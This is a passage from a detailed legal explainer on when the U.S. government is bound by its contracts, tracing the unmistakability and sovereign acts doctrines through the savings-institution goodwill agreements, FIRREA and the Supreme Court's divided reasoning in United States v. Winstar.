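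The Cherokee Nation thus lost under the same rule that had protected the Jicarilla Apache Tribe from its lessees five years earlier. The result is uncomfortable because the United States had promised the Cherokee almost complete sovereignty over their new lands. The Court had also said in *Merrion* that any doubt about whether Congress had taken away a tribe's power should be resolved in the tribe's favor. Rehnquist answered that the 1970 decision had already been generous to the Nation.

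*Cherokee Nation* also shows that a claimant cannot always avoid the doctrine by asking for money. The Nation was entitled to compensation only if it owned the riverbed free of the servitude, so a court could not award anything without first finding that the government had surrendered the servitude. Souter later gave the simpler example of a taxpayer who sues for a refund under a promised exemption, where ordering the refund would block the tax as effectively as forbidding its collection. The *Winstar* plurality used this reasoning to narrow the doctrine to cases where enforcing the contract would block a sovereign power. However, *Cherokee Nation* is weak authority for the doctrine, because Rehnquist rested most of his opinion on the law of navigable rivers and wrote only two sentences about unmistakable terms.

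### Why courts insist on clear words

The U.S. Supreme Court plurality identified two purposes in the old state cases. One was to limit how far a legislature's contracts could restrict later legislatures. Rhode Island taxed the Providence Bank 31 years after chartering it. The legislators who granted the charter in 1791 could hardly have known what revenue the state would need by then. If courts had read exemptions into charters that did not mention tax, the state would have lost part of its tax base without any legislature deciding to give it up.

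The other purpose was to avoid difficult constitutional questions. If a court reads a charter as a promise never to tax a bank, it must then decide whether the legislature had the power to make that promise and whether the Contract Clause forbids the later tax. A court that finds no promise can uphold the tax without answering either question. In a federal case, the court avoids deciding how far Congress can bind later Congresses, and Souter acknowledged that the doctrine is part of the reason courts have not settled this. Avoiding the question is sensible in any single case, but because courts have done so repeatedly, a person negotiating with the government today can't be sure what even perfect wording would achieve.

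The first purpose is also easier to accept for a bank's tax bill than for a promise the government made to get something in return. Someone who gives value for a promise and reads it in the ordinary way may later find that it protected much less than both sides thought. The usual answer is that a claimant who cares about future changes in the law can ask for a term covering them. That is fair to an oil company with lawyers, but less fair when the government writes the agreement and offers everyone the same terms, as it did with California.

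Souter explained that the doctrine covers only powers that could affect a contract for some reason other than cancelling it, such as the power to tax or to control navigation. Congress could not escape its obligations by passing a statute that made one contract, a class of contracts, or all government contracts unenforceable. Without that limit, the beneficiaries in *Lynch* would have lost, because their policies contained no unmistakable promise that Congress would never repeal them.

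### Powers that no contract can surrender

Under the reserved powers doctrine, a state cannot contract away certain powers, even if the contract explicitly says it does. Mississippi granted a company a charter that expressly allowed it to run lotteries, but later outlawed lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court held that "the legislature cannot bargain away the police power of a State", meaning its power to protect public health, safety and morals. In a 1914 railroad case, the Court called this power "inalienable even by express grant". It had already held in *West River Bridge v. Dix* (1848) that a state's contracts do not surrender eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

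It is hard to say why these powers differ from the power to tax, which *Jefferson Branch Bank* allowed a state to contract away. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Court described what a state must keep as "an essential attribute of its sovereignty". But in the Court's *Merrion* opinion, Justice Marshall used nearly the same phrase for a tribe's power to tax, while accepting that clear enough words could surrender it. One practical difference is that a state can try to raise the money it loses from a tax exemption elsewhere, whereas a binding promise to permit lotteries would leave it unable to stop something it had come to regard as harmful.

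These cases concern state governments. In *Winstar* the government argued that the doctrine applies equally to federal contracts, and Souter replied that this "may be so" but did not matter to the result. He also left open whether the United States could give up its control over navigation even in unmistakable terms. If the doctrine does apply to federal contracts, a promise never to regulate some dangerous activity would probably fail, however well it was drafted.

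### Authority to make the promise

A contract may clearly surrender a power that a legislature is free to give up and still not be binding, because whoever signed it lacked the authority to surrender that power. In *Home Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Los Angeles* (1908), a telephone company claimed that its franchise from the city fixed its maximum charges and barred the city from imposing lower ones. The Supreme Court called the surrender of a governmental power by contract "a very grave act". It required that both the surrender and the authority to make it "clearly and unmistakably appear", and it resolved every doubt in favor of the government keeping the power. The company lost because the state had not clearly authorized the city to contract away its power to regulate telephone charges.

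Because the delegation must be express, the claimant needs clear words in both the contract and the legislation behind it. Courts are far less demanding about everyday contracts. Souter quoted Nash and Cibinic's textbook for the point that courts generally assume the executive may use contracts to carry out authorized programs unless a statute prohibits or limits it. An agency can therefore buy food or hire surveyors without citing a statute on food or surveying. But it needs more than a general power to contract to promise that the government will stop taxing or regulating someone.

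Even a routine promise does not bind the government if the official who made it lacked actual authority. A private company may have to honor a promise by an agent who only appeared to have authority, since the company put the agent in that position, but the federal government does not have to. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Idaho farmers told the local representatives of a federal insurance corporation that they were reseeding winter wheat land with spring wheat, and the representatives assured them that the whole crop was insurable. But the corporation's published regulations excluded reseeded wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the corporation refused to pay, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

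The reason is Congress's control of public money. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court quoted *Merrill* on the duty of courts to "observe the conditions defined by Congress for charging the public treasury". If a mistaken assurance could bind the government, any local representative could in practice change the rules for spending that money. People who believe what an official tells them therefore bear the loss if it is wrong. *Schweiker* cites lower court decisions that relied on *Merrill* to rule against people who were eligible for Social Security benefits but lost them after asking about them and getting answers that may have been wrong.

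Justice Robert Jackson dissented in *Merrill*. Justice Holmes had written in 1920 that people "must turn square corners when they deal with the Government", and Jackson saw no reason why that duty should be "a one-way street". His objection is strongest for people like the farmers, who had no practical way to check what the local office told them. A company negotiating a large contract can ask which statute authorizes the promise and have its lawyers read it.

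Someone worried about a change in the law can also ask the government to promise compensation instead of surrendering its power. In *Amino Bros. Co. v. United States* (1967), the Court of Claims wrote that the government cannot bind itself not to exercise a sovereign power, but can agree to pay the other party's extra costs if it does. The first half is stricter than the Supreme Court's cases, which allow a government to surrender at least its power to tax if it does so in clear words. The second half describes a risk-shifting promise, which leaves the government free to change the law but requires it to pay the resulting costs. The official who makes such a promise still needs authority to commit the money.

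Several of these rules can apply to a single promise. Consider an owner of rural housing who wanted a court to exempt a loan from the 1988 restrictions on early repayment. The owner would have to show that the note unmistakably surrendered Congress's power to change the repayment terms, and that a statute clearly authorized the agency to surrender it. The right to repay "at any time" would probably not be enough, for the same reason that California's exit clause was not. The rules differ in how much a well-drafted contract can do about them:

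| Rule | Question for the court | When it applies | Does clear drafting overcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakability doctrine | Did the contract surrender a sovereign power? | A claimant argues that a contract prevents the government from using a power such as taxation | Yes, if the words allow no other reasonable reading |
| Reserved powers doctrine | Is this a power that no contract can surrender? | A state has promised not to use its police power or eminent domain; its application to federal contracts is unsettled | No |
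| Express delegation | Did the legislature clearly authorize this body or official to surrender the power? | A city, agency or official has promised to give up a power of government | Not by itself, because the legislation must be clear too |
| Actual authority | Could this official lawfully make this promise? | An official makes any promise for the government, including a routine one | No, because the authority must come from a statute or a valid regulation |
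| Sovereign acts defense | Did a public and general act prevent performance? | The government has failed to perform a valid contract | Sometimes, if the contract makes the government pay for a change in the law |

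## The promises made to savings institutions and the 1989 law that broke them

In the 1980s, federal regulators made the contracts at issue in *Winstar* to find buyers for failing savings institutions, which take deposits and lend the money mainly for home mortgages. The contracts depended on capital rules that Congress could change, but none had a clause stating who would bear the loss if it did.

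Federal regulation of the industry began in the Depression, when some 1,700 of about 12,000 savings institutions failed. Congress created the Federal Home Loan Bank Board (the Bank Board) to regulate the institutions, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), under the Board, to insure their deposits. The regulators required each institution to hold capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the owners' losses first, and the insurer pays only after the capital is gone. The government could seize an institution that had too little capital.

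### Why regulators needed buyers

Savings institutions borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones. In August 1981, according to the Federal Circuit's *Winstar Corp. v. United States* (1993), 85 percent of their assets were long-term mortgages with fixed, below-market rates. More than half of their interest-bearing debts were short-term certificates that paid high market rates. The industry was paying more to borrow than it earned by lending, and it lost about $4.5 billion in each of 1981 and 1982. Eighty-one institutions failed in 1981, 252 in 1982 and 102 in 1983, a total of 435.

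FSLIC could not afford to close every insolvent institution. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, its reserves fell from $6.46 billion in 1980 to $4.55 billion in 1985, when the Bank Board estimated that closing them all would cost $15.8 billion. The Board had already cut the capital requirement from five percent of assets to three between November 1980 and January 1982, and it had adopted accounting rules more lenient than the accounting profession's own. By 1984 those accounting rules overstated the industry's capital by $9 billion. The looser requirements let weak institutions stay open but raised no money to pay the depositors of institutions that had already failed.

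The regulators therefore looked for healthy institutions and outside investors to take over the failing ones, and called these takeovers supervisory mergers. Over 300 took place between 1980 and 1986, compared with 48 liquidations. How much the policy saved is unclear. FSLIC's director said in 1982 that assisted mergers had historically cost about 70 percent as much as liquidation, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in 1989 that FSLIC might be understating the cost of the mergers. The estimates also mattered legally, because FSLIC could not spend more on helping a buyer than a liquidation would have cost.

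### How a supervisory merger worked

In a hypothetical case, a failing savings institution owes its depositors $100 million. Its only assets are mortgages on which borrowers owe $100 million, but the loans pay so little interest that they would sell for only $90 million. A buyer of the institution would take on $10 million more in debts than it received in assets, and FSLIC doesn't have $10 million to cover the difference.

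The merger fills this gap on paper because the buyer records the $10 million shortfall as goodwill, an intangible asset. This makes sense in an ordinary takeover, where a buyer who pays more than a company's identifiable assets are worth is presumably paying for something else, such as its reputation or loyal customers. In a supervisory merger there may be nothing else of value, and the buyer accepts a bad price because the regulators will let it treat the overpayment as an asset, which they called supervisory goodwill.

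The regulators then count the goodwill as capital. Suppose the buyer has $8 million of capital before the merger. Without the goodwill, the merged institution would have minus $2 million, and the government could close it on its first day. With the goodwill, it still has $8 million, although nobody has put in any money.

The buyer also gains from the timing of two entries in its accounts. Because goodwill loses its value over time, the buyer writes it off in equal parts, here over 35 years, at an expense of about $0.29 million a year. The mortgages are on the books at $90 million, but the borrowers will repay $100 million. The buyer records that $10 million discount as income over the average life of the loans, here seven years, which adds about $1.43 million a year. The merger therefore produces a paper profit of about $1.14 million a year for seven years, or $8 million in all. Over the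 next 28 years, only the write-off remains, and it cancels the $8 million.

The income from the discount is real, since the borrowers repay in full, but it only makes up for the low interest they pay until then. If the buyer wrote off the goodwill over the same seven years, the two entries would cancel out each year. The longer schedule let the buyer report profit earlier and left the expense to later managers, some of whom tried to postpone it again by buying more institutions.

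Some buyers also received a capital credit. If FSLIC put $4 million in cash into the example merger, ordinary accounting would reduce the shortfall, and so the goodwill, to $6 million. With a capital credit, the buyer would count the $4 million as capital and still record the full $10 million of goodwill, counting the same money twice. Under a three percent capital requirement, the extra $4 million of capital would support about $133 million of assets.

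Buyers had good reasons to get these terms in writing. The Bank Board's regulations did not explicitly state that goodwill counted as capital. In 1983 the Financial Accounting Standards Board required buyers of savings institutions to write off such goodwill at least as fast as they took the discount into income. It also ruled out the double counting. After that, a buyer could get the long write-off period or a capital credit only if the regulators agreed to depart from normal accounting.

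### The three contracts

The three deals that reached the Supreme Court differed greatly in size, but each new institution would have been insolvent from the start without the special accounting. The figures in the table come from the Supreme Court's opinion and the two earlier Federal Circuit opinions.

| | Glendale, 1981 | Winstar, 1984 | Statesman, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | First Federal of Broward County, Florida | Windom Federal, Minnesota | First Federated, Florida, and three institutions in Iowa |
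| Supervisory goodwill | About $734 million | $10.6 million | $25.8 million |
| Write-off period | 40 years for most of it, 12 years for $18 million | 35 years | 25 years |
| Capital credit | None | None | $26 million |
| Net worth without the special accounting | Minus $460 million | Minus $6.7 million | Almost minus $9 million |
| Government's estimate of its saving over liquidation | About $750 million | $7 million | $50 million |

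Glendale was a profitable California institution with $277 million of capital. Broward, whose debts exceeded its assets by about $734 million, approached it in September 1981, and the two merged in November. Glendale's main contract with FSLIC, the Supervisory Action Agreement, did not mention goodwill. But its integration clause, which defines what belongs to the contract, included any resolutions or letters that the regulators issued at the same time. One of these was the Bank Board's resolution approving the merger. It required Glendale to account for goodwill according to a Board memorandum that allowed write-offs over as long as 40 years, and to supply an accountant's letter justifying the amounts and periods. The promise that Glendale later enforced is therefore spread across several documents.

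In 1983 FSLIC invited bids for Windom, and a group of private investors formed Winstar Corporation to buy it. Under their plan, Winstar would contribute $2.8 million and FSLIC would contribute $5.6 million. The contract again included the Bank Board's resolutions and letters. In a forbearance letter, which sets out how far regulators will hold back from enforcing their usual rules, the Board allowed Winstar to write off its intangible assets over up to 35 years.

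Statesman, an insurance and holding group, asked FSLIC in 1987 about buying a single subsidiary of First Federated. FSLIC replied that it would help only if Statesman acquired all of First Federated and three troubled institutions in Iowa. Statesman put in $21 million and FSLIC $60 million. This was the clearest of the three promises because the contract stated that $26 million of FSLIC's money would count as regulatory capital. The Bank Board's resolution approving the deal expressly allowed the 25-year write-off. The government later conceded that the capital credit was a term of the contract, but not that the term would survive a change in the law.

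### What FIRREA changed

The mergers did not rescue the industry. By the end of 1988, FSLIC's debts exceeded its assets by more than $50 billion, and in the first quarter of 1989 depositors withdrew a record $28.5 billion from savings institutions. By then, supervisory goodwill made up $18 billion of the industry's regulatory capital. This goodwill was worth nothing to the insurer when an institution closed, so it did not protect taxpayers from losses.

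Congress responded with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which became law on August 9, 1989. *Public Law 101-73* (1989), as the act is also known, abolished FSLIC and the Bank Board, the two agencies that had made the promises. A new Office of Thrift Supervision in the Treasury took over as regulator ("thrift" is another name for a savings institution).

FIRREA set three minimum standards for capital:

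- Tangible capital had to be at least 1.5 percent of total assets, and no goodwill counted.
- Core capital had to be at least 3 percent of total assets. Goodwill did not count here either, except under a transition rule.
- Risk-based capital, which depends on how risky an institution's assets are, had to be broadly in line with the requirement for national banks.

The transition rule covered supervisory goodwill that existed on April 12, 1989. At first, an institution could use this goodwill to meet up to half of its core capital requirement, but the permitted amount fell each year and reached zero at the end of 1994. Congress also limited the remaining write-off period to 20 years. The transition rule helped institutions that were short of core capital, but no transition rule covered a shortage of tangible capital. If the invented institution had faced these standards just after its merger,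 its tangible capital would have been minus $2 million.

The statute did not mention capital credits, but the new regulator treated them the same way as supervisory goodwill. In January 1990 it told institutions to stop relying on their old accounting concessions when calculating their capital. More than 500 savings institutions reported failing at least one of the three standards.

Winstar and Statesman fell short of the standards as soon as they took effect. The government seized Winstar's institution in May 1990 and Statesman's in July. Glendale met all three standards at first, but only after taking costly measures to replace its lost goodwill. It fell below the risk-based standard in March 1992 and avoided seizure by raising a large amount of private capital.

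The broken promises may not have caused all of this harm. The Federal Circuit noted in 1993 that Winstar might have failed the new standards even if it could have counted all its goodwill. Congress was free to raise capital requirements for everyone, and the contracts did not promise that the requirements would stay low. This doubt would affect the amount of damages, but not whether the government broke its contracts.

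### The lawsuits before 1993

Many savings institutions first asked federal district courts to stop the regulator from applying the new standards to them. They argued that a savings provision in FIRREA, a clause that keeps some existing arrangements in force, protected their agreements. Several won, but the courts of appeals reversed all of those rulings. Most of the appeals courts held that any remedy would have to be money, which institutions could seek in the Court of Federal Claims.

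Winstar, Statesman and Glendale accepted that Congress could abolish the accounting treatment and sued there only for damages. Chief Judge Loren Smith ruled for Winstar in 1990 and again in 1992, and for the other two in July 1992. He held that the government had made binding promises and that neither the unmistakability doctrine nor the sovereign acts defense excused it from paying. Because many similar cases were waiting, he allowed the government to appeal on liability before any trial on damages.

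### The panel decision for the government

In May 1993 a Federal Circuit panel reversed by two votes to one. Chief Judge Helen Nies held that FIRREA was a public and general act because it disallowed the accounting methods for the whole industry. But she accepted that this did not settle the case. When a new law makes a contract between private parties less valuable, a court still has to ask which party took on that risk, and she likewise asked whether the government had taken it on here.

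Nies found that the buyers had taken on the risk that the rules would change. In her view, the resolutions and letters recorded only what the rules allowed at the time, and a promise to keep those rules would have had to be unmistakable. She pointed out that capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone, so the buyers knew they could change again. The buyers could have asked for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if the law changed, since their contracts already included indemnities against other risks, such as undisclosed debts. She also rejected the argument that the unmistakability doctrine does not apply to claims for money. Damages are a remedy for breaking a promise, she reasoned, so the government owed nothing if it had never promised to keep the treatment in place.

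Judge Pauline Newman dissented, relying on a clause in the Winstar and Statesman contracts that said the Bank Board's resolution would prevail over a conflicting regulation. She thought the clause showed that the parties had foreseen new rules and agreed that the old treatment would continue. Nies answered that the next sentence of the clause allowed for later amendments, and that the change had in any case come from a statute, not a regulation.

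Newman's reading of the clause is better on regulations, because giving priority to the resolution would mean little if the Board could override it with a new rule. But Nies was right that the clause did not mention Congress, so the clause alone does not show that the government agreed to pay if Congress intervened.

### The reversal by the full court

In August 1993, less than three months after the panel's decision, the Federal Circuit vacated it and agreed to rehear the case with all its active judges. In *Winstar Corporation Fsb v. United States* (1995), the full court ruled for the institutions by nine votes to two. Judge Giles Rich, who had joined Nies's opinion in 1993, was now in the majority.

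Chief Judge Glenn Archer first held that all three institutions had express contracts allowing them to count their goodwill as capital and write it off over the agreed periods. The parties had negotiated these terms at length, and no healthy institution would agree to a merger that immediately put it in breach of the capital rules. This is strong evidence that the accounting treatment was part of the bargain, but weaker evidence that the regulators guaranteed it for 40 years, since a buyer might have gambled that the rules would last. The specific write-off periods support the idea of a guarantee, because negotiating a period of decades would have been odd if the government could withdraw the treatment the next day at no cost.

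The government also relied on a clause stating that the contracts did not require either side to do anything unlawful. Archer read it as a precaution against terms that were already illegal when the parties signed, not as an "escape hatch" that let the government avoid paying by outlawing its own performance.

The two opinions disagreed about what happens when a contract does not address a change in the law. Nies thought the institutions bore the risk of a new law unless the contract put it on the government. Archer held that a new law does not change a contract's terms unless the contract says so. His approach is closer to ordinary contract law, in which a party that fails to do what it promised must pay unless it has an excuse. It also limited the unmistakability doctrine, which the court thought existed to protect the power to legislate. An order to pay damages left FIRREA in force, so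 the court saw little threat to that power beyond the financial incentive to keep promises.

The full court also disagreed with the panel on the remaining defense, sovereign acts. Archer looked only at FIRREA's goodwill provisions, not at the whole statute. Supervisory goodwill could arise only from a merger in which FSLIC took part, and the statute specifically named this goodwill, as members of Congress had recognized when they debated breaking the agreements. He concluded that these provisions were aimed at the government's own contracts and were not public and general.

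That conclusion is open to question. The main rule excluded all goodwill from core capital, including goodwill from private takeovers that did not involve the government. Congress singled out supervisory goodwill mostly to phase it out more gently, and Archer conceded that its treatment was less harsh than that of other intangible assets. His better point was that the law had the effect of ending an arrangement that the regulators had proposed as a substitute for cash.

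Judge Alan Lourie dissented on this issue alone. He agreed that the government had made the promises and thought it unfair to break them, but he saw no difference in principle between FIRREA and the silk embargo in *Horowitz*. *Sun Oil*, on which the majority relied, involved one official refusing one permit, whereas FIRREA reorganized an entire industry. Nies also dissented and repeated that the regulators had never promised to pay if Congress intervened. She would have left the institutions to argue that the law had taken their property, a claim with a different measure of compensation.

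The government took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard argument on April 24, 1996.

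## How the Supreme Court decided United States v. Winstar

On July 1, 1996, the Supreme Court ruled for the three savings institutions by seven votes to two, but the seven disagreed about why. Justice Souter wrote the plurality opinion. Justices Stevens and Stephen Breyer joined all of it, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined all but two subsections. Justice Antonin Scalia, with Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed that the government was liable but rejected much of Souter's reasoning. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ginsburg joined three of the five parts of his opinion.

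The government raised four defenses that no private defendant could use: the unmistakability doctrine, the reserved powers doctrine, the requirement of express delegation and the sovereign acts defense. Seven justices rejected all four but disagreed about why. Their disagreement still matters to anyone negotiating with the government because it affects how explicit a promise has to be and which later laws can excuse the government from keeping it.

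### A promise to bear the risk of a change in the law

Before turning to the defenses, Souter accepted the lower courts' finding that each institution had a contract entitling it to count its goodwill as capital. The government's petition had not asked the Supreme Court to review that finding, and he said the Court was no better placed than the lower courts to evaluate the documents. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, points out in its digest of the ruling that he still evaluated them at some length.

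The government argued that the Bank Board's resolutions and letters merely described its policy at the time. Souter found this implausible, because the contracts listed those documents among the parties' agreements. He agreed with the Federal Circuit that it would have been irrational for a healthy institution such as Glendale to risk immediate insolvency on a policy that the regulators could drop. The government also argued that nobody could have relied on the capital rules because they had changed so often. Souter thought the frequent changes gave a buyer every reason to want a contract.

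He agreed with the government that the contracts did not prevent Congress or the regulators from changing the rules. He read the contracts as a promise to cover the institutions' losses if a rule change stopped the government from giving them the agreed treatment.

This reading follows the way contract law treats promises about things the promisor cannot fully control. In 1881, Holmes gave the example of a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. No court would order the promisor to make it rain, but the promisor must pay if it doesn't. Similarly, the Bank Board could not stop Congress from rewriting the capital rules, but it could commit the government to pay if Congress did. Souter found support in a 1993 Federal Circuit decision about a contract that incorporated the government's policy on space shuttle launches. The government remained free to change the policy, but it had promised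 to bear the cost of the change.

The comparison with rain is imperfect because Congress is part of the government that made the promise. This difference doesn't help the government, since a party normally cannot excuse a breach by pointing to an obstacle it created itself.

A better criticism is that the contracts did not mention payment for a change in the law. Souter conceded that clearer language would have prevented the dispute, and that its absence was surprising in such large and complex deals. But the government could have been clearer too, and he cited a 1991 case in which regulators had expressly reserved the right to change another savings institution's capital requirements without owing it anything. He also didn't think the contracts needed to mention damages, since a party that breaks a contract normally owes them anyway.

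### Why the unmistakability doctrine did not apply

The Federal Circuit had held that the unmistakability doctrine does not apply in suits for damages. Souter did not go that far. He reasoned that if enforcing a contract would block the government from using a sovereign power, the claimant has to show that the government unmistakably surrendered that power, even if the claimant wants only money. Otherwise, ordinary interpretation of the contract is enough.

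Souter placed government contracts along a range. At one end is a promised tax exemption, where damages would refund the tax and so undo it. At the other is a contract to buy food for the army. The government gives up no sovereign power by promising to buy food or by paying damages to the supplier. Most contracts lie in between, including those that the government can perform only by using, or not using, a power that private parties lack. Souter would apply ordinary contract rules to such a contract if a court can reasonably read it as putting a risk on the government, and if paying damages would not in effect stop the government from using the power.

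He thought the savings institutions' contracts met both conditions. The institutions did not ask to be exempt from FIRREA. Even if the government had to make up the whole capital shortfall, Glendale would still need to hold real capital, and the deposit insurance fund would have the protection Congress wanted. FIRREA also did not require the institutions to pay the government anything, so damages would not refund money collected under the law. In *Bowen*, by contrast, compensation would have returned the contributions the new law required public employers to make.

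Under Souter's reasoning, Congress cannot escape liability merely by passing a statute that makes government contracts unenforceable. The unmistakability doctrine gives the government no defense in that case, and Souter added in a note that the sovereign acts doctrine does not either. If Congress had left the capital rules alone in 1989 and only declared the goodwill agreements void, the institutions would have had a much easier case.

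He also gave a practical reason for keeping the doctrine narrow. Later changes in policy can affect contracts to supply a welfare program, run a privatized service or buy surplus property. If every such contractor needed an unmistakable promise, bidders would trust the government less and charge it more. Rehnquist answered that the government had contracted since the nation's founding with no shortage of bidders that he knew of. Neither justice offered figures on bids or prices, so this part of the argument rests on a plausible prediction of how contractors behave.

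### Objections to the risk-shifting reading

Scalia objected that in nearly every contract, a party assumes liability for nonperformance. He quoted another remark by Holmes, that the duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that one must pay damages for not keeping it. If that is right, a court can describe almost any government promise as risk-shifting and never reach the unmistakability doctrine. Scalia added that the Court's earlier cases had not made the defense depend on the kind of contract.

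Souter replied that Holmes's remark overlooks specific performance, which courts order in a fair number of cases. He also pointed out that the companies in the old Contract Clause cases had not asked for damages. His reply shows that some promises are more than promises to pay, but not how a court should stop a claimant from presenting one of them as a promise to pay.

Rehnquist illustrated that problem with a 1908 case. St. Louis had let street railway companies use its streets in return for payments that included $25 a year for each car, and it later added a tax based on the number of passengers. The companies sued to stop the tax and lost. Rehnquist wrote that under the plurality's approach, a clever lawyer would say that the city had implicitly agreed to bear the risk of a new tax, and would ask for damages instead of an injunction. The companies would end up as well off as if a court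 had blocked the tax, a result he compared to *Alice in Wonderland*.

Souter's answer to this example was that the damages would consist of the tax itself, so a court would treat the claim as one for an exemption, however the lawyer worded it. But he suggested that damages are likely to have the same effect as an injunction only where a claimant wants back what it paid the government. That would limit the unmistakability doctrine largely to taxes and similar charges, although *Cherokee Nation*, which concerned control of a river, does not fit this description well.

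Rehnquist also accused Souter of begging the question. He argued that the unmistakability doctrine exists to determine whether a contract surrendered the power to regulate, so a court cannot first decide by ordinary interpretation that the contract only shifted a risk, and then declare the doctrine irrelevant. He added that nobody could know whether damages would amount to an exemption until a court had calculated them, and no court had yet done so for these institutions. He thought a rule for interpreting contracts was of little use if a court could apply it only after interpreting the contract and assessing the damages.

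Souter replied that a court can use ordinary interpretation to find that a contract contains a term without finding that the term is unmistakable. He accepted that a court should require unmistakable wording from the start if the relief the claimant wanted would block a sovereign power. His reply answers the charge of circularity only if a duty to pay does not itself restrict the power to legislate. If it does, the promise to pay needs unmistakable wording too.

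The government argued that paying damages would limit its power to legislate, because the prospect of large awards could deter Congress from passing laws that the country needs. Souter admitted that this could happen indirectly, but said that all regulation has costs. Congress had shown it was willing to bear these costs when it authorized FSLIC to guarantee buyers "against loss". He also thought it unfair for the government to accept a risk and then shift the cost to its contracting partners. Breyer added in his concurrence that the government's argument would require unmistakable wording in every contract, because every debt leaves less money for other purposes. He considered a rule based only on the amount owed arbitrary.

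Despite these replies, a Congress facing large damages might still leave a bad rule in place. But the government's promises had secured mergers that spared it the immediate cost of closing the failed institutions. If it could change the rules without paying, its contracting partners would bear that cost instead. Congress also changed the rules in 1989 despite Representative Henry Hyde's warning that courts could well treat the goodwill agreements as formal contracts.

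Souter rejected the reserved powers and express delegation arguments using the same distinction between paying and surrendering power. He saw no surrender of sovereign power, so the regulators needed only the authority to promise money. The statute that created FSLIC gave it a general power to make contracts. A 1978 provision allowed it to guarantee a buyer against loss "by reason of" merging with a failing institution. In 1987 Congress also recognized FSLIC's authority to let institutions use goodwill to meet their capital requirements.

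The 1978 provision is the most important of the three because it authorized a promise to pay. It did not mention losses from a later statute, and one could argue that FIRREA, rather than the merger, caused the institutions' losses. Souter's broader reading is reasonable because the merger left the buyers dependent on goodwill, but a statute that mentioned changes in the law would have been stronger authority.

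### Whether FIRREA was a public and general act

Souter read *Horowitz* as an attempt to put the government in the position of a private contractor. A contractor normally can't use an obstacle it created as an excuse for not performing. On Souter's reading, the sovereign acts defense only lifts that bar for the government when the obstacle is a public and general law. The government must still show that the law would excuse a private party in the same position. Souter held that the government failed on both points.

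The government proposed that a law should count as public and general if Congress passed it to regulate and to advance the general welfare. Souter objected that the Court assumes a public purpose behind every act of Congress, so every law would pass this test. Separating regulation from business would not work either, because the capital rules protected FSLIC's fund much as a private insurer's conditions protect the insurer, and a private insurer could have made a similar agreement with an institution it insured.

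Souter's own test depends on where the burden of the law falls. A law can be public and general if it affects the government's contracts only incidentally, as the silk embargo did, but not if it has the "substantial effect" of releasing the government from its contractual obligations. Souter presented this as a middle course. The government can still use the defense if it gets some benefit from the law, as it did when the embargo excused the late shipment of Horowitz's silk. But if the government could always separate its role as lawmaker from its role as contractor, the words "public and general" would serve no purpose. He also considered asking whether the law's main purpose or effect was to free the government from its contracts, but thought that courts would struggle to compare the effects on public and private contracts.

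Souter cited the debate in Congress to show that FIRREA had this effect. Opponents of the capital rules said the bill broke the government's word. Representative Gary Ackerman complained of "changing the rules in the middle of the game", and three members of the House Banking Committee wrote that Congress had reneged on the goodwill agreements. Supporters did not deny that the agreements existed. Representative Dan Rostenkowski said they were "not contracts written in stone", and Representative Henry Gonzalez called them bad deals. The House defeated two amendments, by Representatives James Quillen and Hyde, that would have protected some of the institutions. The Senate paid less attention to the issue, but Mark Hatfield and Alfonse D'Amato warned there that the bill would break agreements with the government.

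This is good evidence that Congress knew about the contracts and expected the law to override them, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Souter acknowledged that nobody had told the Court how much money the government would save if it won, and he relied on Congress's expectations because the Court had no evidence against them. He also did not say what share of a law's impact would count as substantial.

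Rehnquist complained that the test would send judges searching through speeches to learn whether Congress had wanted to save the government's money or to protect people with savings in the failing institutions. Souter answered that he used the congressional debate only as evidence of the law's effect. His opinion is inconsistent on this, because he had earlier contrasted ordinary regulation with laws "tainted by a governmental object of self-relief", where "object" means purpose. Rehnquist also gave the example of a tax reform that raises revenue by closing loopholes. This is less persuasive, because the final version of Souter's test concerns release from contracts, and most taxpayers have no contract with the government about their taxes.

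Rehnquist would have asked whether the law was a general regulatory measure. FIRREA filled 372 pages, had more than 150 sections and reorganized the regulation of the whole industry. Its capital rules applied to every savings institution, whether or not it had an agreement with the regulators. Souter replied that Congress can hide the repudiation of a contract in a long statute, and can almost always word a law in general terms. He also noted that neither Rehnquist nor the government had given figures comparing how often the new rules forced institutions with and without agreements to raise capital. Those figures would have been the best evidence on either side. The government was raising the defense, so it was reasonable to expect it to provide them, but without them Souter's finding of a substantial effect rests largely on what members of Congress said.

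### Whether impossibility would have excused the government

Souter then assumed that FIRREA was public and general and asked whether the government could meet the ordinary requirements of the impossibility defense. O'Connor rejoined him for this part.

To succeed, the government had to show that both sides had assumed, as a basis for the contract, that the capital rules would not change. At oral argument, however, a justice asked whether tighter capital rules were exactly what the parties had assumed might happen, and the government's lawyer replied, "Exactly." He meant that the buyers had known the risk, but his answer defeated any claim that the change was unexpected.

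Souter reasoned that a promisor who wants protection from a foreseeable risk central to the deal should ask for a term that provides it. If there is no such term, a court may infer that the promisor accepted the risk. That inference was stronger for the contracts with the savings institutions because they dealt with regulatory treatment and, as he read them, put the risk of a change on the government. A party that takes on a risk by contract cannot then use that risk as an excuse for not performing.

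The regulators' inability to control Congress made no difference. People often accept liability for events beyond their control, and the government does so routinely. Souter cited a clause, required by federal rules in certain service contracts, that makes the government pay more if the Department of Labor raises the wages or benefits the contractor owes its workers. The clause shows that an agency can promise to pay for another agency's decision. It also shows that government lawyers know how to write such a promise explicitly, which gives some support to those who thought the goodwill contracts should have contained one.

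Both sides accepted that the buyers and the regulators had foreseen new capital rules, but they disagreed about which party should have asked for a clause covering them. Souter applied the ordinary rule that the party making a promise must protect itself, while Rehnquist applied the unmistakability doctrine, which put that burden on the party receiving the promise. Rehnquist warned that under Souter's approach the government would almost always bear the risk of a change in regulation. Souter said that the government might still satisfy the impossibility defense in some contracts with regulated industries, but he gave no example.

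### Breyer's concurrence

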